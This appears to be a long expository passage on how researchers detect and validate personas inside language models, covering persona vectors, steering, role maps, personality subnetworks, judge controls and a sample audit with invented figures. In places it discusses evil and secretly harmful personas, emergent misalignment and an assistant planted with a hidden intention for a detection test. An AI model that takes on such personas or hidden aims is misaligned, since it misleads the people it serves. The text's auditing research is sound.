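Wang, Zhuang and Liu also argue that the language of the training text causes the traits, for instance that frequent commands make a model more extraverted. Their figures do not support this example. Across the 11 versions, the correlation between the share of commands in the text and extraversion is about −0.3, and with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero. The mathematical version's training text had by far the most commands, yet that version scored 2.99 on extraversion, below the original model.

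Even if the differences were clearer, training a separate model on each kind of text could not show what happens in a mixed corpus. Suppose a model trained on forum posts averages 4 on extraversion and one trained on legal documents averages 2. A model trained on both could average 3 by keeping the two kinds of writer as separate personas or by merging them into one moderate persona. The scores of 4 and 2 would be the same in either case. Llama-3-8B had also learned from a broad mixture before the experiment began, so each version shows how extra text changes a model already trained on that mixture, not what one kind of text would produce alone.

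A better experiment would add a third model, trained on both kinds of text together. The tester would give it the whole questionnaire in each conversation, after a passage from either a forum or a legal document. If the model had kept the writers separate, its answers should resemble the forum model's after a forum passage and the legal model's after a legal one, including how the answers vary together. If it had merged them, its answers should stay near 3 after both. Wang, Zhuang and Liu did not train a model on all their domains together, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

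## Looking for personas inside the network

When a model answers 3 to a statement about parties, the network computes more than a hundred thousand numbers to choose that single token. If the model's weights are public, researchers can record these numbers and look for signs of an outgoing or a withdrawn persona. They can also change the numbers and see whether the answers change. Researchers have used these methods to find internal patterns that correspond to single traits, but showing that several traits belong to one persona is much harder.

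### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Llama-3-8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the information at the current token. Each part adds its results to the list, number by number. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its values at a given layer the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

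You can think of the activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes, such as raising the fifth number by 2 and lowering the ninetieth by 1. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions, and that a point's position along a direction reflects how strongly the concept applies. If extraversion has such a direction, the activations should lie further along it when the model writes as an outgoing person.

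### Building a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the usual recipe for finding a trait's direction in 2025. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it to base models, which do not reliably follow instructions:

1. Write prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite. For evil, one prompt described a character called Alex who meant to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Twenty such questions in five wordings gave 100 replies.
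2. Have a second model score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard replies that fail on either.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each remaining reply, then over all the replies of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector, v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average for replies with the trait and h⁻ the average for replies without it. To steer the model, the researchers change the activations h at that layer while it writes:

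h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.1, steering moves the activations by a tenth of their typical length.

Subtracting one group's average from the other's produces a persona vector whatever the model has learned. A model with an outgoing persona and a withdrawn one would give an extraversion vector, but so would a model with a single persona that can write either way on request. Averaging also removes information about how individual replies differed within each group.

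### Traits that form early in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the recipe to 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during its initial training. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of that training. Before this point, the model could not write coherent replies that showed the traits, so the directions may have formed earlier.

The four traits developed at different rates. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. The vectors also kept changing. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, though that is still far above the near-0 similarity of two random vectors in such a large space.

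Even the early vectors could steer the finished Assistant, although preference training had weakened their effect. The result mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect after post-training.

Even a successful steering vector may affect replies unevenly. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 towards evil, its average score on one test rose by 11.2 points, but the standard deviation of the change was 26.5. Steering probably changed some replies a lot and many others very little.

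These vectors show that the model learned to distinguish evil from harmless text very early, but they don't show that it had learned an evil persona by then.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues started from whole characters instead of single traits. They asked three post-trained models to play 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they paired five prompts with each of 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A second model sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for full and partial role play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

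They used principal component analysis to find the main differences between these vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 of these directions to account for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The first component, which closely matches the Assistant Axis, was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and roles such as ghost and bard were towards the other. The other components were less consistent. The second ran from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

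Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant by rescaling each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. On the first component, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end. On the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint. This average position could reflect either one blended character or several that alternate.

The map also captures only 19% to 34% of the variation in the network's activations during ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the reply.

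To see whether post-training had created these components, the researchers gave the base version of Gemma the replies that the post-trained version had written. The components were nearly identical in the two versions. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but this test does not show that it would write them unprompted. For more direct evidence, the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them continue "My job is to". The models then described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist, more often and religious purposes less often.

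A model's position on the map can change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. A questionnaire given after a long emotional conversation may therefore measure a different character from one given after a request for code.

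### Is the Assistant still there when it plays a role?

All the roles on this map came from post-trained models following instructions, so they may not be independent characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered as the default Assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features, then kept the features that were active often enough and distinguished the three settings.

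They then counted the features that any two settings shared. A feature belonged to a setting if its average activity there was at least half of its highest average in any setting.

| Layer | Assistant and role play | Role play and story | Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

The roles shared far more features with the Assistant than the stories did. In the two later layers, the stories had none of the features that brought out the Assistant's traits when the researchers strengthened them. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and content.

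This study covered only four roles in a small model, though its key findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. It suggests that a map of assigned roles partly shows how one Assistant varies its performance. Recording activations while a model continues stories or other documents is probably a better way to find personas it learned from writers.

### Sorting 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to find out which traits post-trained models show by default and which they can show under steering. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and at the strongest steering, and the researchers sorted the traits by these scores:

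- **Natural** traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from it.
- **Steerable** traits scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- **Intractable** traits scored below 70 and gained at most 10 points, or the recipe could not produce a usable vector.

| Type of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural | Steerable | Intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | Steerable | Intractable |
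|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Primary teacher (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out the trait "evil" because the model refused to write the examples the recipe needs. The labels do not depend heavily on the thresholds. Changing the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15 changed the labels of at most ten traits per model.

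The natural traits were mostly ones that developers would want. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits such as exaggeration and flattery. So steering can bring out a trait that barely shows in a model's usual personality score.

However, a steerable trait need not come from a hidden persona. Steering may only show that the model can exaggerate the trait. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random directions of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the network in general. gpt-oss-20b also judged both models' replies, including its own.

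The researchers then tried to elicit the missing evil trait by extracting a vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral. With this vector, the original model's average evil score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. For scores between 0 and 100 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is √(61.6 × 38.4) = 48.6, which occurs only if every score is 0 or 100, so most replies must have scored close to one extreme or the other. In some replies, the model started reasoning towards something harmful, then switched to a safe answer.

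A persona combines several traits, so it matters whether trait vectors work together. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong, and in 67, one trait dominated. In the other 40, all of which paired two steerable traits, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone. The researchers used both vectors at full strength, and weaker steering might have worked better. Still, adding an outgoing vector to a humorous one may not produce an outgoing, humorous persona.

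### Personality subnetworks

Another way to look for a persona is to remove the parts of the network that it seems not to need. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, did this without any further training. They gave a model text that fitted a persona and measured the average size of each activation. Each weight in the network multiplies one incoming activation, so they gave it the score

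importance = |weight| × average size of the activation.

For example, a weight of 0.5 on an activation that averages 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.8 on an activation that averages 1 scores 0.8. Within each group of weights that feed the same output, the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to zero. The list of weights to keep is called a mask, and those weights form the persona's subnetwork. For opposite personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting, the researchers used a second version of the method that favoured weights whose importance differed most between the two.

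The masks worked better than describing the persona in a prompt. With the best masks, Llama-2-13B chose the answer that matched the target behaviour 56.5% of the time for power-seeking and 66% for wealth-seeking, compared with 41% and 44% with prompting. Fine-tuning did better, at 64% and 71%. The task had two possible answers, so random guessing would match the target about half the time. Prompting was therefore a weak baseline, and the power-seeking mask was only slightly better than chance. The masks also improved role play. On questions about characters from the television series *Friends*, accuracy rose from 18% with prompting to 42% with masks.

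The masks for opposite Myers–Briggs types were almost the same, so their subnetworks overlapped almost entirely. The masks differed by an average of 1.34% between introverts and extraverts, 1.08% between feeling and thinking types, 0.76% between judging and perceiving types, and 0.75% between intuitive and sensing types. In a model with 13 billion weights, 1% is about 130 million, so these differences could still have large effects.

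The method could not reliably distinguish INFJ from INFP, or ISTJ from ESTJ. Near the top of the network, the cosine similarity of their activations was 0.99 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second. INFJ and INFP differ only in judging versus perceiving, and the masks for those two traits were very similar. But ISTJ and ESTJ differ only in introversion versus extraversion, the traits whose masks differed most, so a larger difference between masks does not guarantee distinct personas.

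Ye and colleagues used a mask to turn Llama-3-8B from its usual ENFJ type into an INFP, then restored one set of weights at a time to find out which ones mattered. With the full mask, the model scored 15 for perceiving and 4 for judging. Restoring one set of MLP weights in an early layer changed these scores to 6 and 13, back towards its usual judging type. Restoring a set of attention weights in the first layer had little effect. But restoring the MLP weights also lowered the feeling score from 17 to 11, even though ENFJ and INFP are both feeling types. The change may have disrupted the model as well as partly restoring its usual persona.

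### Where in the network personas differ

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, compared how each layer of three 32-layer models represented statements that did or did not fit a given persona. They tested 14 personas: the Big Five traits, five ethical views and four political positions. The representations of the two kinds of statement were furthest apart in the last third of the layers.

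Distances alone can mislead because activations may become larger in later layers. Cintas and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores, which don't depend on overall scale. These scores compare how close each point is to its own group and to the other group, with 0 meaning that the groups overlap and 1 that they are clearly separate. For agreeableness in Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last one, so the separation did improve. But the early score of 0.50 suggests that much of the difference comes from vocabulary, since agreeable and disagreeable statements use different words.

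The ethical personas also overlapped more than the political or personality ones. The researchers searched the last layer of Llama-3-8B for the activations that best identified each persona. All five ethical views had 17.6% of the layer's activations in common, compared with 9.4% for the four political positions and 7.6% for the Big Five traits.

Personas may be easiest to tell apart at different layers from those where the model selects one. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which steering worked best in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones. Zeng and colleagues most often had the best results at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. This would make sense if the middle layers influence which character the model writes as and the later layers turn that into particular words. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in a Llama model, persona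 vectors changed sharply at layers where the activations for ordinary replies did not, so the change seems specific to personas rather than part of the general stages of processing.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If steering with a vector makes a model more polite, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is how the model represents politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that this does not follow. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output is approximately

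change in output = α × J × v,

where α is the strength and J is a table that lists how much each output changes when each activation changes. Some directions v₀ may have no effect on the output, so that J × v₀ = 0. Mathematicians call the set of these directions the null space of J. Then

J × (v + v₀) = J × v + J × v₀ = J × v,

so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. If there is one such direction, there are infinitely many vectors with the same effect, because v₀ can have any length.

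Two vectors can have the same effect even if their cosine similarity is negative. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the rest of the network uses only the first. The vectors (0.48, 0.88) and (0.48, −0.88) have a cosine similarity of about −0.54, but adding either one raises the first activation by the same amount, so they have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath found a real case with this similarity. They extracted vectors for five traits from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B in two ways, by taking the usual difference of means and by finding the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a similarity of −0.54, yet the tone of the resulting text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Across all traits and both models, the difference was below 0.27 standard deviations.

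In another test, they added random directions at right angles to each persona vector. This changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This second result is less surprising, since a random direction among thousands will rarely affect politeness much. Two vectors can also give similar results because neither has much effect, so such comparisons are most informative when steering clearly works. The proof covers only small changes, where the formula is a good approximation.

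The result means that vectors for "shy" and "withdrawn" could point in quite different directions and still produce the same character, so a tester should not count two personas based on the angle between the vectors alone. It also helps explain how an early vector from OLMo-3 could steer the finished model even though its similarity to the final vector was only 0.3. A vector that reliably makes a model outgoing still shows that the activations at that layer affect extraversion, even if many other vectors would do the same.

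### A trait is not a person

Naming more traits does not necessarily reveal more personas. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted vectors for eight named personas and estimated that they covered between 1.85 and 3.74 independent directions, depending on the model, so the vectors overlapped heavily.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found similar overlap among 385 trait directions. Two components, one for intellect and competence and the other for warmth, explained 59% of the variation. Psychologists found much the same two dimensions in 1968, when they asked people which trait words seemed similar. This suggests the model has learned how people think traits go together, which may differ from how they go together in actual writers. For example, a model could link "shy" with "gentle" because people often describe characters that way, even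 if shy writers are no gentler than others.

Other methods give different numbers of dimensions. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the activations of three post-trained models playing about 2,000 characters, and estimated that the activations lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. But the number of dimensions does not give the number of personas, because a single dimension can contain two separate groups, ten groups or a continuous range.

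The curvature matters when a tester tries to create a character halfway between two others. A straight line between an outgoing character and a withdrawn one may pass through a region where the model has no character, just as a straight line between two cities on a globe passes underground. Xu and colleagues therefore measured distance along paths through neighbouring characters. They took one character, a second that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently, and checked whether the second was closer to the first than the third was. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was closer 68.2% of the time when measured along these paths and 62.1% of the time when measured in a straight line. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the third character's very different behaviour should have made the test easy, so internal distance is still a poor guide to how similarly two characters behave.

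Activations halfway between those for outgoing and withdrawn writers are also ambiguous. The model may be writing as a moderate person, or it may not yet have inferred which kind of writer it is continuing. Shai and colleagues found that activations in small networks can represent probabilities for several hidden states, so a midpoint could reflect this kind of uncertainty. More text should help distinguish the two cases, because the activations should move towards one end as evidence builds up if the model is uncertain, and stay in the middle if it is writing as a moderate person.

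### What would show separate personas

Beckmann and Butlin propose that a persona is a region of this space with natural boundaries. The model should tend to enter the region and be hard to move out of it, and while there it should behave like one coherent character across unrelated topics. They suggest three candidates: the Assistant, the evil character that appears in emergent misalignment, and a character that claims to be conscious.

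Their evidence is only partial. They point out that different kinds of harmful advice move models in similar directions, but Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code are nearly unrelated. They also argue that models leave the Assistant region only under pressure from the conversation. In the drift experiment, however, the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the Assistant Axis, so the model may simply have been following the topic. If a region were hard to leave, the model should tend to stay in it even after the topic changes. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because each message in a conversation depends on the earlier ones.

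A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives better evidence that a persona can persist. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, they left the text unchanged but edited the stored results of processing the model's earlier replies, pushing them about 15% towards the Assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit, and a language model in all ten with it. So the model's current persona depends partly on these stored results. But the experiment covered only one conversation and one direction, so it does not show that there is a boundary between the two characters.

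*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tested for stable regions more directly, by having models talk to copies of themselves. Repeated conversations by the same model ended in similar regions, and these regions differed between models. This is the right kind of test, but showing that one model has several personas would require its conversations to end in several separate regions.

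Xu and colleagues report that professions such as teacher and doctor form dense clusters, while fictional characters are more isolated. This pattern remained when they compared characters from equally crowded regions. However, the researchers supplied the written descriptions that the characters came from, and descriptions of teachers tend to resemble one another. A dense cluster also isn't necessarily separated from its surroundings by a gap.

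A better test would look for groups without assigning any personas:

1. Have a base model continue thousands of passages by different writers, then put the same questions to it after each one. Record the activations separately for each passage. The passages have to differ, because identical text gives identical activations.
2. Compare passages on the same topic, so that groups of writers do not turn out to be groups of subjects.
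3. Fit statistical models with separate groups and with a continuous range, and see which better predicts the passages left out of the fit. Principal components alone cannot settle this, because they depend only on variances and correlations.
4. Check whether the same groups appear when the questions concern humour, risk or politics. If they appear only for questions about parties, the tester has found levels of extraversion, not whole personas.
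5. Start the model between two groups and let it continue writing. If the groups are stable personas, it should usually move into one of them and stay there when the topic changes.

Real groups can still be hard to see. If the activations in two equally common groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Rare personas are even harder to see because they add less to the variance. A group that makes up a share w of the passages, with its centre a distance D from the centre of the rest, adds w(1 − w)D². This is 0.25D² for a persona in half of the passages, but about 0.01D², or 25 times less, for one in 1% of them. Such a rare persona could easily be absent from the leading components, so the tester should also read the most extreme cases, as with questionnaires.

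## Checking that a persona was found and not created

If a tester tells a model with an average extraversion score of 3 to be withdrawn, and it gives withdrawn answers, this does not show that the model had a withdrawn persona before the tester asked. A good chatbot can play a character invented on the spot. If asked to answer as a retired ferry inspector who distrusts round numbers and loves brass bands, it will do so at once, even though the training text probably contains no such person. It will also give plausible answers about parties and gambling, which the description doesn't mention.

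Life stories, further training and steering raise the same doubt. There is no sharp line between finding a persona and creating one, because the model also builds the ferry inspector from things it has learned, such as how inspectors write. But a tester can check whether a suspected persona does anything that an equally detailed invented character does not. If the model learned the persona from real writers, a short text should be enough to call it up, and any of its traits that nobody mentioned should match those writers' traits.

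### Planting personas and looking for them

A search method should first work on a case where the tester knows the answer. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method that describes how two models differ, and tested it by planting personas. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but one received an extra instruction to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, a Buddhist or someone who wants to be rich. There were 36 personas, with four runs for each:

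1. Both models read the same statements and wrote freely about whether they would say such a thing. The statements came from 36 categories, one for each persona.
2. For each category, GPT-5 read about 20 replies from each model and wrote a short description of how they differed.
3. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, read the description and one new reply at a time, without knowing which model had written it. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the reply fitted each side of the description. Each description had 80 such trials.
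4. A statistical test kept the descriptions whose scores separated the two models better than chance.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each remaining description named the planted persona.

In one example, the planted persona believed in Hinduism and the statement was that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary model cited science and said it had no personal opinions. The other model discussed the Vedas and dharma, and GPT-5's description mentioned a "Hindu-dharma lens", which the judge counted as a match.

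Step 4 needs a correction because it tests dozens of descriptions. If the two models were identical, each description would still have a 5% chance of passing an ordinary test, so about two of the 36 would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false alarms. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no difference. The procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i where

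p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × q.

It then accepts the first i results. With q = 0.05, at most 5% of accepted results are false alarms on average, if the tests are independent or positively related. Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. Without a correction, the fourth would also pass because 0.045 is below 0.05.

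On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions from categories other than the persona's own passed the test. When the scores were used to rank one new reply from each model, they ranked the two correctly 94% of the time within a description's own category and 88% in other categories. In all 144 runs, at least one description from another category named the planted persona, and on average 65% of the other categories produced such a description.

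The 65% is better evidence than the perfect record. With 35 descriptions per run, a judge that wrongly saw a match 5% of the time would find at least one false match in 1 − 0.95³⁵ = 83% of runs. The judge agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample of descriptions, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (77%). Anyone repeating the experiment should also ask the judge about personas that nobody planted, to measure its rate of false matches. Some of the other categories were closely related to the planted persona, since the list included seven religions and both "wealth" and "resources".

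A good method should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, and none of the 135 descriptions based on personality statements passed. When the prompts instead asked the models to finish sentences about people and professions, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, mostly because the version trained to forget gave vaguer or less accurate answers.

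### Personas that are hard to recover

The share of other categories that revealed a persona ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a wish to influence the world. Differences between the personas the researchers had planted accounted for 82% of the variation, and differences between repeated runs accounted for less than 1%, so a low rate was not just due to chance.

Pope and colleagues give two reasons for low rates. Some personas are weakly expressed. The model rarely opposed LGBTQ rights or immigration even when told to, probably because it tends to avoid positions that it treats as harmful. Other personas are narrowly triggered. The opponent of legal abortion (42%), the supporter of gun rights (46%) and the atheist (48%) sounded like anyone else except in response to statements about their subject.

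A wider range of questions should bring out a narrowly triggered persona. Pope and colleagues doubt that any choice of questions would help with a weakly expressed one. But they report recovery above 99% when the statements came from the persona's own category, which suggests that direct questions about even weakly expressed personas can reveal them. To find a withdrawn persona, the tester would have to think of asking about parties.

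Awkward subjects are worth including, even if the model always gives the same cautious reply to them. Statements opposing LGBTQ rights were one of the better probes. They revealed 87% of the other personas, although the persona that held those views was the hardest to find.

### Why natural personas are harder

In this experiment, the second model wrote every reply under the instruction. So the results show that the method can recover the effects of an instruction, which is much easier than recovering a persona that a model learned from scattered writers and shows only occasionally.

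Rarity alone makes a big difference. Suppose the second model had used the persona in only 1% of replies and otherwise wrote like the first. The chance of ranking two replies correctly would fall from 94% to 0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.44%. Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials needed to detect a chance that is Δ above 50%:

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3Δ²).

For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842. With Δ = 0.0044, N is more than 100,000 for each description, instead of 80.

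The method also needs a comparison model that lacks the persona. Ordinary training does not produce one, because the same network learns from outgoing and withdrawn writers together. Minder and colleagues had one only because they had planted the persona in the training text themselves. Comparing a base model with its Assistant shows what post-training changed, but it would not reveal a persona that is equally common in both.

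A tester with only one model could compare two groups of its conversations instead. The tester could group the conversations by how the model answered questions about parties, then use the method to look for differences in what it wrote about food or neighbours. The subjects have to be different because the groups would always differ on the answers used to define them.

### Invented characters as a control

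*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models play ten established characters, whom they may know from training, and ten newly created ones. All 12 models in this comparison did better with the established characters, in both English and Chinese. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.5 out of 100 with established characters and 26.4 with new ones, while Qwen3-8B scored 13.5 and 13.4.

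Wu and colleagues suggest that models play established characters from knowledge gained in training and new ones from the prompt. If so, the gap between scores for the two kinds roughly measures what the model knew before the prompt. However, the score compares each reply with GPT-4.1's reply as the same character, so a gap near zero may only mean that both models benefited equally from knowing the established characters. The gap may also reflect how easy particular characters were to play, since there were only five of each kind per language.

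For a fair control, the invented characters should match the suspected persona in number of traits, length of description and number of example lines. Their traits should rarely occur together in real people. The tester can then measure how much text it takes before the model's answers fit each character.

When the tester uses further training instead of a prompt, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a possible measure. It adds up −log₂(probability) for each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the same sum computed with the finished model. The difference is the amount of information, in bits, that the model absorbed from training. If withdrawn writing adds 150 bits and equally complex writing by an invented character adds 900 (both figures are made up), the model had probably learned most of the withdrawn persona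 already. The paper is about abilities, though, so the measure may not work as well for personas.

An assigned role may also leave the model's default habits in place. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models act out 40 stories from books and scripts. They compared the character's choice at 3,846 decision points with what the same model did without the persona. The characters stayed in role throughout, but the stories all became flatter and cooler than the originals and left their tensions unresolved. A tester who only checked whether the character was recognisable would have missed this shift.

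There are similar signs inside networks. When Danilov and colleagues strengthened certain features, the Assistant broke in with comments on how it would play the part, in most cases even after the persona had replied. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that tracks which tasks the Assistant prefers. Steering along it changed how often six assigned personas chose a given task, from about 5% to about 95%. This may mean that all six shared the Assistant's way of choosing. The direction may instead track how closely the model follows the persona prompt, an explanation the paper also discusses. Consistent with this, steering along the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil.

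### Random directions, wrong descriptions and second judges

A strong push in any direction can change what a model writes, so a persona vector's effect has to be compared with that of a control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two controls of the same strength as the real vector. One was a random direction. For the other, they randomly swapped the labels "with the trait" and "without the trait" on the replies and recalculated the vector. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls at every point in training they compared. The controls mostly lowered the sycophancy score.

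One or two random directions are not enough. In *GEMS* (2026), which steered a model towards certain groups of words, 4 of 18 tests with random vectors reached statistical significance, although the effects had no consistent direction. A safer approach is to try many random directions and calculate

p = (1 + number that do at least as well as the real vector) / (1 + number tried).

The lowest possible p-value is 0.25 with three random directions and 0.01 with 99. Even with 99, a vector for an invented character such as the ferry inspector would probably beat the random directions too. Beating them shows that a vector has a specific effect, but to judge whether the persona was already there, the tester also needs vectors from invented characters for comparison.

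Descriptions also need a control. In Amram's experiments, a base model scored answers by how well they fitted a description of the assistant that wrote them. The description "has a hidden intention" perfectly separated an owl-loving assistant's answers from ordinary ones, although that assistant had no hidden intention. The scores apparently reflected that it had received some unusual instruction. The description of a secretly harmful assistant passed a stricter check, because descriptions involving animals or trains barely separated that assistant's answers from ordinary ones. A tester should therefore score every suspected persona's answers against several wrong descriptions too.

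Amram also gave the base model six candidate descriptions at once. It picked the right one 50% of the time when given ten answers and 56% when given thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model would have chosen it for any post-trained model's answers. The method also cannot identify a persona that is not on the list.

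Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, and changing the judge can change the size of an effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their work on evil with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini. Corresponding vectors from the two runs were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.93). But when they extracted the vector from dialogues and tested it on dialogues, steering raised the evil score by about 19 points with the original judge and 46 with the new one. Pope and colleagues changed the scoring model in a comparison of Llama 3 before and after edits to ten facts. The average number of accepted descriptions fell from 29 to 14 with one replacement and 17 with another, but all three scoring models ranked three pairs of models in the same order, from most to least different. These tests may therefore be more reliable for detecting and ranking effects than for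 measuring their size.

An invented character can be just as consistent as a learned one, so the best way to avoid mistaking a character the tester supplied for a learned persona is still to compare its withheld traits with those of real people.

Finally, the tester can try to remove the persona. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, showed that editing a model's weights can make a persona much harder to elicit while keeping the model's answers coherent, though the edit has some drawbacks and can leave traces of the persona. The edited model can serve as the missing comparison. If removing a withdrawn persona that appears on request also makes the model withdrawn less often when no one asks for it, the requested persona and the unprompted behavior probably have a common source.

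### One audit from start to finish

All the figures in this audit are invented. A tester has the base and post-trained versions of an open model. Both average 3 on extraversion, and the tester wants to know whether either version has both an outgoing and a withdrawn persona. Before collecting any data, the tester writes down which results would count as a mixture of the two.

The base model continues 4,000 interviews that all begin with the same neutral lines. Each interview has 12 agree/disagree statements about sociability, half of them reversed, and some open questions about food and neighbours. Half of all answers are outgoing. The variance in the number of outgoing answers per interview is 14.9, compared with 3.0 when each statement appears in its own conversation. Since 14.9 = 3 × (1 + 11ρ), the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.36.

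Agreement with the sociable statements correlates at −0.77 with agreement with the solitary ones, so a tendency to agree with everything cannot explain the result. Starting some interviews with obvious facts and others with obvious falsehoods makes no difference, which counts against simple copying. The tester then fits three statistical models to 3,000 of the interviews and tests them on the other 1,000. The average loss is 12.0 bits per interview for one persona, 9.9 for a continuous range and 9.6 for two personas.

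The model might still have answered the first statement at random and then stuck to its choice. So the tester sorts the interviews into two groups by the answers about sociability and compares the replies about food and neighbours. Of 40 descriptions of the differences, 14 are statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 11 of these are also significant with a second scoring model. Most of the 11 mention jokes or longer stories. When the tester shuffles the group labels and repeats the whole analysis, no descriptions are significant.

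Next, the tester takes passages by 300 real people who have filled in a questionnaire and removes every remark about humour or risk from the passages. The base model is given each passage and asked to answer ten questions on each of the two topics as the writer would.

| Information used to predict the answers | Humour: correct | Risk: correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own passage, read by the model | 67% | 56% |
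| Another person's passage, read by the model | 51% | 50% |
| The person's sociability score, in an ordinary statistical model | 58% | 57% |

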